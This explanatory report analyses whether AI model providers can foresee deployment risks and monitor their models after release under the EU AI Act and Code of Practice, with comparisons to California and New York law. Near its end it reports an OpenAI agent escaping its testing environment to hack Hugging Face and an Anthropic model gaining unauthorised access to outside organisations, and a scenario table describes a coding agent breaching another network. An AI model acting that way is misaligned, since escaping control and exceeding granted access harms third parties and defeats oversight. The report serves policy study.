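# Can AI model providers identify the risks of deployment and monitor their models after release?

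## Who makes AI models, who deploys them, and why the duty is disputed

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. The same model may draft contracts for a law firm, write code for a bank and answer patients' questions for a hospital. A model's provider is the company that develops it and places it on the market, such as OpenAI for the GPT models, Google for Gemini and Meta for Llama. Other companies make many of the products that use these models, and the people who use those products may never deal with the provider.

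Providers of the most capable models have to consider those products too under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign voluntarily. Before release, they must work out what large-scale harm a model could do in use, and they must monitor it afterwards. Providers have objected that they do not control what happens in those products and often cannot see it. The strength of this objection depends on the product, the harm and how the model reaches its users.

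### Models and systems

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as an architecture and its trained parameters. The architecture is a plan for a computation, and the parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that training fills in. An AI system is a model plus other components, including at least an interface that takes in requests and returns answers. EU lawmakers made the same distinction in recital 97 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. For example, ChatGPT is a system that ran on the model GPT-3.5 in early 2023.

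AI models are harder to separate from AI systems in practice than in theory. A finished product combines the model's original parameters with written instructions that accompany each request, filters that block certain answers, databases that the product consults and sometimes a small set of extra parameters from later training. Sun and colleagues had to decide case by case whether each of these parts belongs to the model or the system. In the documents they reviewed, they counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", many of which merely describe a model as a part of a system.

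Two cases that Sun and colleagues discuss show why it matters whether a problem lies in the model or in the application built on it. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. It faulted them rather than the underlying model because it found that components of the application had drawn out the material. In Italy, by contrast, the concern was with the model. The data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data behind GPT-3.5, and OpenAI got the service reinstated by adding disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that changes to the service could not reach data the model may already have absorbed.

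### From the provider to the hospital

In an invented but ordinary case, a provider trains a general-purpose model, and a cloud company hosts it, running it on its own servers and selling access over the internet. A software firm buys that access and builds a triage assistant, a program that reads a patient's description of symptoms and suggests how urgently a doctor should see them. A hospital then buys the assistant for its emergency department. The software firm is a downstream provider because it builds someone else's model into its own AI system. The hospital is a deployer, which the Act defines as a body that uses an AI system under its own authority, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

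A patient types that their chest has felt tight since breakfast. The assistant combines this message with the software firm's instructions, and perhaps the hospital's own triage rules, and sends everything to the model on the cloud company's servers. The model's answer appears on the screen of a nurse, who accepts or overrules it. Some hours later the hospital knows whether the patient was having a heart attack, but the companies that supply the software, servers and model don't find out unless the hospital tells them.

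The lawyer Teichmann argues in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) that legal duties in such a chain should depend on, among other things, what each party controls and can foresee. The provider controls the architecture, the training data and the built-in safety mechanisms, but it cannot ensure that a human checks the answer in the emergency department. With the cloud host added, the hospital case divides roughly as follows.

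| Party | Decides | Sees | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Training data, built-in refusals, when and how to release | Its own test results; real use only as far as contracts and technical access allow | The model itself, and the terms of use |
| Cloud host | Which customers get access, where the model runs | Accounts and volume of traffic; contents only if the arrangement permits | Access: it can suspend a customer |
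| Downstream provider | Instructions, connected data, interface, intended use | Requests and answers, if the hospital lets them leave the building | Everything around the model, including which model to use |
| Hospital (deployer) | Which patients and staff use the assistant, who checks its answers | The patient, the nurse's decision and the outcome | Working practice; it can switch the assistant off |

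No row combines knowledge of how the provider built the model with knowledge of what happened to the patient. Documentation and logs partly close this gap. The provider has to document the model for the companies that build on it, since they need "a good understanding of the models and their capabilities" (recital 101). Teichmann notes that deployers of high-risk systems must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. The European Commission counts systems that assess whether somebody can receive a certain medical treatment as high-risk, and a triage assistant comes close to that description. But the provider can't use the hospital's logs until someone sends them.

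Real supply chains are more complicated than this one. A large technology company may be provider, downstream provider and deployer at once, and then it sees much more than the table suggests. There may also be a downstream modifier, a company that trains the released model further, for example on medical records, before anyone builds a product on it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that this further training creates a legal problem. Product liability law can usually treat a component as separate even after it is built into a larger product, so a court can ask whether the component or the assembly was at fault. Further training changes the component itself, and afterwards nobody can cleanly determine whose work caused which behaviour. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, also finds that AI supply chains are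 already more complex than the Act's drafters had in mind.

### Hosted and open-weight models

The model in the hospital case is hosted, which means it stays on the servers of the provider or a cloud company and customers reach it over the internet. If a serious fault turns up, someone can correct or withdraw the model for all its customers.

An open-weight model has trained parameters (the "weights") that anyone can download and run. If the software firm had chosen one, it could have installed the model on a machine in the hospital. The provider might then never learn that the hospital exists, and it could not recall the copy. The provider could still test the model before release, publish documentation and read what others report about it. Open release therefore limits monitoring far more than it limits identifying risks beforehand, although it also gives the provider a wider range of uses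 and modifications to consider.

Teichmann explains that the Act treats open models more lightly because holding a provider to some duties becomes impractical once it has given up control, so the burden moves to whoever deploys the model. However, *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Act has no open-source exemption for models with systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and the Act sets the initial threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations in training. The provider of a very capable open-weight model therefore has the same duty as a competitor that hosts its model, but far fewer means of carrying it out.

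### Where a risk sits

Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. For some harms, both depend mostly on the model, and for others they depend mostly on what people have built around it.

If a model can explain how to make a chemical weapon, that knowledge is in its parameters and is carried into every product built on it, whether a tutoring service or a triage assistant. The provider can bring in chemists to test for it before release without knowing who the customers will be. The European Commission gives lower barriers to chemical and biological weapons as an example of systemic risk. The danger also depends on things outside the model, since one product may have a filter that another lacks, and Wang and colleagues note that carrying out such an attack still takes real-world capabilities. But the provider can examine a large part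 of the danger in the model itself.

The wrong triage decision, by contrast, is a deployment-level risk, one that depends on where, how and by whom a model is used. A model may do well on medical exam questions, and a patient with a heart attack may still end up in the waiting room because the software firm instructed the assistant to keep the urgent queue short, or because the nurse, who has forty patients, has stopped checking. A provider that tested the model alone would find neither cause. Wang and colleagues use the term "framing trap" for the mistake of judging a technology apart from the people and institutions around it. They think this mistake is largely unavoidable for anyone who evaluates a general-purpose model by itself.

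Many cases are mixed, though. If the model itself underrated the symptoms of heart attacks in women, every triage product built on it could have the same fault. Each hospital would see the harm a few cases at a time, and the provider would be best placed to fix the model.

(One hospital's triage errors would not amount to a systemic risk. They fall mainly under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, whereas the Code's safety chapter concerns, as the European Commission puts it, only "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". The hospital is useful here because it makes the division of knowledge easy to see, and that division is the same when the stakes are larger.)

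### The disputed duty

The provider's duty is to identify deployment-level risks before release and to gather information on the model's behaviour, use and effects after release. EU texts call the second part "post-market monitoring", and the following sections call it monitoring after release. A provider may well manage one part without the other, because identifying risks depends on prediction and monitoring depends on access.

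Microsoft argued in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025) that model providers should not have to evaluate a model for every present and future deployment scenario relevant to a risk, because that is the job of those who build and run the systems. It also argued that monitoring deployments can invade privacy and conflict with the requirements of highly regulated customers, so providers should only have to investigate and act on the reports they receive.

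The regulators' reasoning starts with the number of systems that may be built on one model. Under recital 101, this gives the model's provider "a particular role and responsibility". According to the recitals of the Code, the software around a model can change its effects and weaken its safeguards, so the assessment has to cover that software "as reasonably foreseeable". Information about what led to a serious incident is also often scattered, and it may be lost by the time the provider hears of the incident unless someone has already set up a way to collect it.

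Microsoft was commenting on a draft and had an interest in the outcome. It repeated the point about the next draft in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), and Google asked in its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* (2025) for a list limited to risks that providers can effectively mitigate at the model level. These are lobbying papers that the companies sent to German ministries, according to their entries in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, 2025). The companies' interest alone is no reason to dismiss the papers. The ACM Europe TPC (2024), a policy committee of the computing society ACM, also complained that a significant portion of an earlier draft seemed to depend on how others deploy the models.

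Wang and colleagues, one of whom works at Microsoft Research, make the strongest legal case for the objection. Many final uses of a general-purpose model are hard or impossible to foresee, and courts do not usually hold telephone makers liable for crimes people arrange by phone. They still do not conclude that providers should be exempt, because providers keep access to the core components, control what they release, and are so few that everyone else in the chain depends on their choices. The telephone comparison is also weaker for a hosted model, which its provider can change after the sale.

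Much of the dispute depends on what counts as "reasonably foreseeable". No provider can list every product that others will build on its model, but one that sells to medical software firms can foresee that its model will be used for triage, and probably that tired nurses will use it. How useful this foresight is without the details of a particular hospital is a separate, empirical question.

### Four senses of "feasible"

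People who call the duty feasible or infeasible may mean any of four things, and they often talk past each other because of it.

People who say that providers can identify risks and monitor their models may mean that this is technically possible, in that a method exists that would work with the data and access the provider has. Monitoring every privately run copy of an open-weight model is not possible in this sense, and no budget or change in the law would by itself let the provider see those copies.

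They may mean that monitoring is lawful. A provider might easily be able to store every message that passes through the hospital's triage assistant, but the messages contain health data, and data protection law, medical confidentiality or the hospital's contract may forbid storing them. Microsoft's remarks about privacy and regulated customers concern this legal question.

They may mean that companies have the money and skilled staff for it, and then the answer varies with the company. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, judged the draft's most intensive requirements mostly feasible for big companies, but added that this "doesn't mean all is well". His view is compatible with that of the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, which expected the safety chapter of the third draft to take significant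 resources and make compliance harder for European providers.

Or they may mean that the work is useful enough to justify the effort, given what else the same people could be doing. Microsoft raised this kind of objection when it complained that parts of the third draft would use up "finite risk management resources" without clear added value. A measure can pass the other three tests and still fail this one. For example, the provider of the triage model might lawfully and cheaply count how often the assistant answers "urgent" without learning whether those patients needed urgent care.

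## What the law asks of model providers

Whether the duty is feasible, in any of these senses, depends on its wording. The EU's AI Act states the duty in a few lines, and the Code of Practice turns them into steps a company can follow. Microsoft's objections from early 2025 were to drafts of the Code, and the final text of July 2025 differs from those drafts in several places that matter here.

### Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act

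Article 53 applies to every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, and most of it concerns documentation. The provider must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies. It must also give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. Annexes to the Act list what the provider must include, such as the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of AI systems it can go into and the provider's acceptable use policy. Article 53 also has duties on copyright and on summarising the training data, but these have little to do with deployment. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk.

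A small company with an ordinary language model therefore has to describe the uses it intends, but Article 53 does not require it to find out how customers use the model.

Article 55 adds four duties that apply only to providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack. The duty to assess covers risks that may come from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. The word "use" makes it hard to argue that other people's use of a model lies outside the Act's rules for models. However, the duty covers only large-scale risks, and the article leaves open how much of that use a provider has to examine.

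Monitoring after release has a weaker legal basis. Article 55 does not name it, and recital 114 lists it as one example of how providers should keep assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not create duties of their own. A provider could therefore argue that the Act lets it choose another method, but it is hard to see what that would be, because a provider cannot finish assessing the risks of use, or tracking incidents, before anyone has used the model.

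The Code supplies the missing detail for companies that sign it. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Microsoft, and lists xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter only. Meta is not on the list. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show by other means that it does. Under the Code's own objectives, even adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A statement by the safety chapter's drafters on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives OpenAI's o3 as an example of the models they had in mind in 2025.

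### From a list of risks to an updated report

Under recital (b) of the European Commission's safety chapter, the chapter applies only to models, but providers should still take into account the architecture of the system, the surrounding software and the computing power available when the system runs, all "as reasonably foreseeable". The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate", "best practice" and "state of the art", but not "reasonably foreseeable".

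Under Measure 2.1, a provider identifies risks in two ways. It compiles a list of its own, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For this it uses general research, what it has learned from monitoring, and information about serious incidents and near misses, which are events that could have become serious incidents but did not. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. Whatever this exercise turns up, the provider must also include four risks that the Code specifies:

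- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers

An appendix lists sources of risk that concern deployment, such as the number of business users and end users, the level of human oversight, and the use of a model for applications that do not match its capabilities. The tired nurse in the emergency department would fall under human oversight. But a risk must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, which rules out one hospital's errors.

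Under Measure 2.2, a provider develops "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk that describe how it might occur. For cyberattacks, a criminal group might use a hosted model to find flaws in hospital software, or a company's coding agent might break into an outside network during a routine task. The provider has to build its later risk modelling on these scenarios, so any gap in them carries through to the rest of the assessment. The measure sets no minimum number, so a provider with only three scenarios could claim to comply.

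Measure 3.5 requires providers to monitor their models after release. A provider must gather information on the model's capabilities, tendencies and effects to judge whether a risk has become unacceptable and whether its report to the AI Office needs an update. If the provider builds its own products on the model, it must monitor the model inside them. OpenAI, for example, must monitor its models in ChatGPT.

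For everything else, providers must "take into account" eleven example methods. They can collect feedback from end users, open anonymous reporting channels, offer forms for reporting incidents, pay people who find faults, support community evaluations and public leaderboards, and talk regularly with affected groups. They can search software repositories, known malware, forums and social media for patterns of use, and support independent research. They can also log and analyse inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy, collect information on breaches of their use restrictions, and monitor what outsiders cannot see, such as the hidden reasoning a model writes before it answers.

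Of these methods, only logging and the monitoring of hidden reasoning clearly need access to the model's traffic. The provider of an open-weight model could use most of the others, and so could a provider whose customers forbid it to store their data. The Code requires less than its critics sometimes suggest, since no provider has to read every customer's messages. Its weakness is that a provider might set up a reporting form and a bounty for faults, call that appropriate, and learn very little about what happens in hospitals.

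The same measure gives outside evaluators a right that they did not generally have before. The provider must give "an adequate number" of them free access to the most capable version on the market, to its reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safety measures. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it cannot normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. None of this is required if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment. Because the evaluators do not get access to customers' data, they can test what a model would do with its safeguards removed, but they can see no more than the provider can of how a particular triage assistant behaves.

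The provider is supposed to record what it learns in its Model Report, which it gives the AI Office by the time of release. In the report, the provider explains why it considers the risks acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions they would no longer be acceptable, and what it has assumed about how others will use the model and build it into systems. Under Measure 7.6, the provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification no longer holds, such as a material change in the model's use or integrations. Suppose a provider considered its model safe partly because customers used it for chat, and a year later many of them have connected it to live servers and let it act without supervision. The provider would then have to reassess the risk, even though it had not changed the model.

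If a provider deliberately changes its model, it must finish updating its report before releasing the change. If customers change how they use the model, the provider has "a reasonable amount of time" to update the report after it becomes aware of the grounds for doing so. For its most capable models, it must also submit an updated report at least every six months unless, for example, the model's capabilities and tendencies have not changed since the last one. That exception could excuse the regular update even if use has changed a great deal, and the provider would then have to update the report only if it became aware of grounds to do so.

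Measure 10.1 is also limited to what the provider knows. The provider must document how the model is integrated into AI systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware". These limits are fair, since nobody can report what they don't know, but they also give providers a reason not to look, because a provider that knows less has less to report. Only Measure 3.5 really counters this incentive, and how well it does so depends on how strictly the AI Office interprets "appropriate".

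### Microsoft's objections and the final text

According to the German Lobbyregister, Microsoft Deutschland GmbH filed both papers on the drafts. It sent them to the German economics ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025, after the written consultations had closed on 15 January for the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and on 30 March for the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Governments were still worth persuading, because the AI Board, on which the member states sit, later joined the Commission in confirming that the Code was adequate.

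*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* demanded that the Code cover only what providers can do entirely at the level of the model. Microsoft's two requests about the second draft, to drop the evaluation of "all existing and future" deployment scenarios and to limit monitoring to reports received, both followed from this broader demand.

In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft accepted that providers might look at the surrounding system, but wanted this to be optional. It wanted to remove near misses from the reporting duties because their scope was unclear and the Act covers only confirmed incidents. It also wanted to remove harmful manipulation from the list of systemic risks. It argued that manipulative behaviour usually emerges from features that others add when they build a product, which makes it especially difficult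 to measure in the model alone, and that Article 5 of the Act already bans manipulative systems. The German internet industry association eco similarly argued that the Code must not contain requirements beyond those of the Act.

The table compares the drafts, as Microsoft described them, with the text that the Commission published in July 2025.

| Draft provision | Microsoft's request | Final text |
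|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model for all existing and future deployment scenarios relevant to a risk (second draft) | Remove | Softened: system context counts "as reasonably foreseeable", and the provider chooses an appropriate number of scenarios |
| Monitor systems in use, for breaches of use restrictions or within the provider's own products (third draft) | Act on reports received; leave the choice of methods open | Partly softened: looking for breaches is one example among eleven, but monitoring the provider's own products is compulsory |
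| Track, document and report near misses (third draft) | Remove or make voluntary | Softened: no separate report, but near misses feed into the risk list, report updates and reports on related serious incidents |
| Harmful manipulation as a listed systemic risk (third draft) | Move to the list of risk factors | Kept |
| Outside assessment before and after release (third draft) | Make optional | Largely kept, with exceptions |
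| Assess each model's safety plans four weeks after notifying the Commission (third draft) | Remove | Removed as a separate step; providers review their general safety framework instead |
| Report every six months on the safety framework (second draft) | Report only after major shifts in risk | Softened: a review at least every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds |
| Commit a set percentage of engineering hours (second draft) | Remove | Removed: resources must be "appropriate" |

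Others had also asked for some of these changes, so the changes don't prove that Microsoft influenced the Code. Microsoft's best-known objection was to a draft and is now out of date, since signatories of the final Code don't have to evaluate a model for every future use. The final Code did not adopt the principle behind the objection, that the context of use should be optional.

Microsoft argued well against compulsory surveillance of customers, but its case for waiting until reports arrive was weak. If a model underrates heart attacks in women, hospitals may blame the nurse or bad luck, and they won't report a fault in the model that they haven't noticed. A provider that also studies complaints, supports research and looks for patterns across products has some chance of noticing the fault, though it might still miss it.

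The objection to reporting near misses has merit because the Code defines them vaguely. Its definition covers any situation in which a serious incident "could have" happened, but it is unclear whether that includes every time a model refuses to help with a weapon or only the times it starts to help and a filter stops it. The drafters made this vagueness less of a burden for providers by dropping the separate report, but they did not resolve it. The AI Office can still learn of near misses, because one that undermines the case for a model's safety is grounds for updating the Model Report.

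The final text conflicts most with Microsoft's view in its treatment of harmful manipulation. For this and the three other specified risks, Measure 4.1 requires providers to define measurable risk levels based on what the model can do. The Code allows other kinds of criteria only for other risks. Providers must therefore take a measurement that Microsoft considers especially difficult. Microsoft is right that the scale of the harm depends on the product, who uses it and whether they know what they are talking to. But persuasive ability is partly a property of the model, and testers can measure some of it in conversations with volunteers. Article 5 doesn't replace such tests, because it bans certain practices but doesn't require anyone to find out in advance how persuasive a model is.

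### The rules for high-risk systems

Several of these objections rest on an argument about the Act's overall structure. Microsoft pointed out that the Act already regulates AI systems in sensitive areas, and asked why model makers should repeat the work.

The rules for high-risk systems include a monitoring duty that is more concrete than the Code's. According to Prighter, a compliance firm, Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes emergency triage of patients, so in the hospital example the duty would fall on the software firm that built the assistant. This is sensible because the firm knows what the assistant is for and has a contract with the hospital. Microsoft's argument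 is largely right for this kind of product.

However, Microsoft's argument now relies on duties that nobody has to perform yet, because EU lawmakers have since postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Microsoft could not have known this in early 2025. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that the rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A triage assistant that counts as a medical device may fall under the later date. Until then, the rules for model providers apply, but those meant to cover deployment don't.

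The gaps in coverage will remain after the postponement ends. The high-risk rules apply to listed uses and to certain regulated products. They usually cover neither an ordinary coding assistant, which somebody could use to prepare a large cyberattack, nor a general chat service that spreads political manipulation. In such cases there may be no high-risk system, and so no provider with a duty to monitor one. Even where the rules do apply, monitoring under Article 72 is meant to check whether a single system still meets its own requirements. If ten software firms build triage products on the same model, each could monitor its own product properly and still see too few cases to suspect the model. The model's provider is better placed to connect those cases, provided the firms tell it what they see.

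Because of the high-risk rules, model providers have a reason not to duplicate the monitoring of individual products. But the rules don't cover systemic risk from uses they don't list, or faults that become visible only across many products.

### California and New York

In the United States, the nearest equivalents are state laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's initial threshold, but its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese technology site, notes that computing power used for retraining counts towards the total.

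A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases a model, it must publish a report with the intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a summary of its risk assessment. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The definition does not cover manipulation of public opinion. If a model causes harm together with other software, the harm counts only if the model materially contributed to it.

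SB 53 has no counterpart to the Code's Measure 3.5 and does not require developers to look for signs of how customers use their models. A developer must follow its own published framework, however, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't. The state can therefore enforce a promise to monitor use that a company makes in its framework, but a company can limit this obligation by promising less. The EU's Code gives signatories less freedom because they all have to consider the same list of methods.

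New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that replaced the ban with disclosure duties much like California's and created an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

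Federal law could override both. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for a federal statute that would displace many of them. An executive order cannot suspend a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

### Enforcement in 2026

The EU duties for providers of new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts only in 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The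 EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). An implementing act in force since 10 August sets out how providers must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

The Commission has also opened channels for hearing about problems without relying on the provider. Gao describes a complaints tool for the public, a confidential tool for whistleblowers, and a channel for downstream providers who believe a model provider has broken its duties under Articles 53 to 55. The software firm in the hospital example could use that last channel if the model's documentation left out a limitation the firm needed to know.

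The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the approach before August had been very cooperative, and that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after public release. A company that ignores a request can expect another and then a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

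The question about use matters because Article 55 does not mention monitoring by name, but the AI Office evidently believes it may ask about monitoring. The question does not set a standard, however, and the Commission has not announced how much monitoring it considers enough.

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI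 and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu concludes that this leaves a gap for dangerous models that a company never intends to release. But Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development, and Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would have an easier case if the company later sold the model, or a version of it, in the EU. A ruling on escapes during testing may settle very little about a provider's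 duties after release, for example when a hospital is using its model.

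## Listing the risks of use before release

Measures 2.1 and 2.2 of the Code require a provider to list a model's systemic risks and write scenarios for them before its customers have built anything on the model. Engineers have long made such lists for aircraft and chemical plants, whose purpose they know in advance. People may use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and critics have argued since at least 2022 that this makes its risks impossible to list.

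### From past incidents to a ranked list

The international standard for risk vocabulary defines risk identification as the "process of finding, recognising and describing risks". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares standards like this one with what AI companies do, and finds that much of the method for identifying risks already exists.

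A provider can start by searching the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, reading what other companies have published about similar models, and interviewing people who know the fields where customers will use the model, such as emergency nurses. Ziosi and colleagues warn that incident databases are a skewed sample. Many depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that drew the most public attention rather than the most likely or worst ones, and they cannot contain anything that has not happened yet. One good reason to do the interviews is that these databases will rarely include a triage error that a nurse caught in time.

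Next the provider lists types of harm. Several research groups have published catalogues of these, such as the AI Risk Repository. Checking its list against them makes the provider less likely to miss a harm, although a long catalogue can look complete when it isn't.

The provider then turns the types of harm into scenarios, because "cyberattack" is too vague to assess. A usable scenario states who acts, what access they have, which product they use and what happens as a result. The three scenarios below are invented, but the first follows a simplified ransomware case that Ziosi and colleagues describe.

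| Who acts | Access | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal group with moderate resources | A paid account on a hosted model | A general chat service | The group collects email addresses, writes malware and convincing messages, and extorts small companies |
| An engineer with no bad intent | An agent that holds passwords for live servers | A coding assistant | The agent breaks into another company's network while finishing a routine task |
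| An emergency nurse | The assistant's rating on a screen | The software firm's triage assistant | A patient with a heart attack stays in the waiting room |

The engineer and the nurse mean no harm, so a provider that considered only criminals would leave them out.

Teams can find scenarios with structured methods such as a HAZOP (hazard and operability) study, in which they apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process. For the triage assistant's urgency rating, this gives three failures: no rating, a rating that is too high and one that is too low. The team then asks what could cause each failure and what would follow from it.

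Finally, the provider ranks the scenarios by likelihood and severity. Some industries set numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI providers have no comparable record from which to calculate probabilities, so the Code also accepts rough categories such as "unlikely" and "high" impact. It helps to keep likelihood and severity separate even when both have numbers. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths and an even chance of 20 deaths would both score ten expected deaths, but they call for very different precautions.

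The results go into a risk register, which should also record the assumptions behind each entry, the methods used and any changes since the last version. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that under the Code a provider repeats the whole process, with new safeguards, until every risk it has identified is acceptable. Companies can base their procedure on a public-domain sample framework from METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The framework includes a step for identifying risks.

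### The argument that the list has no end

A few weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Engler (2022), then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected to the Council of the EU's proposed risk management duties for general-purpose models. In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, he pointed out that customers might use one language model to search legal documents, write advertisements, grade essays or detect toxic speech, and that good design could not guarantee safety in all these uses. He did not see how a company could sell such a model and still run a risk management system for it.

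He proposed requiring developers to give the model itself to customers in high-risk fields, who could then test it inside the finished product and take full responsibility. He admitted that this would do nothing about people who use models for harassment or disinformation, and would probably make that problem slightly worse.

The legal scholars Hacker, Engel and Mauer similarly argued in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023) that regulation should focus on concrete high-risk applications rather than the pre-trained model. They still thought that non-discrimination law might apply to developers, and they wanted to extend the EU's content moderation rules to large generative models.

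A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose a provider distinguishes 20 sectors, 30 tasks, 10 groups of users and 5 ways of building the model into a product. That makes 20 × 30 × 10 × 5 = 30,000 cases. If an analyst spends one day on each case and works 220 days a year, the job takes about 136 person-years, and the provider may release several models a year. One day is also too short to learn how an emergency department works, for example. The categories are arbitrary too. If the provider splits every sector, task, user group and way of building in the model in two, it has 480,000 cases and needs almost 2,200 person-years.

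Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that even a single use cannot be judged from the model alone, because what makes it harmful often lies in context the model cannot access. More analysts would not solve this problem. The paper's main example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email about, say, an urgent deadline, and the malicious part is the attachment or the linked web page. A model would have to refuse to write any emails to guarantee that it never wrote one for phishing. Similarly, someone can create disinformation by asking for accurate summaries of news stories and adding the misleading context later.

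The claim is narrower than the essay's title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and think the argument applies less strongly to failures such as bias and accidents. They accept that some output, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used. They also think it makes sense to study models when the worry is that people rely too much on flawed medical or legal advice, which is close to the failure in the triage case.

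Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies more to defences than to lists of risks. A model may be unable to tell a phishing email from a marketing email, but an analyst can still list phishing as a risk and note that email scanners will help more than refusals by the model. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to find out what new things attackers could do, so that others can prepare. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that deciding which takes careful judgement. A provider would struggle to make that judgement without a list of risks.

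Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more serious difficulty for the duty, which is that developers have an incentive not to look for risks. A developer that finds out its model can be used for hacking, and has no way to prevent this, must admit that it is knowingly releasing such a model. It would be "much better for them to not find out in the first place". Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outside parties to lead this kind of testing. Providers have the same incentive when they write scenarios, which is a reason for someone else to check the list for omissions.

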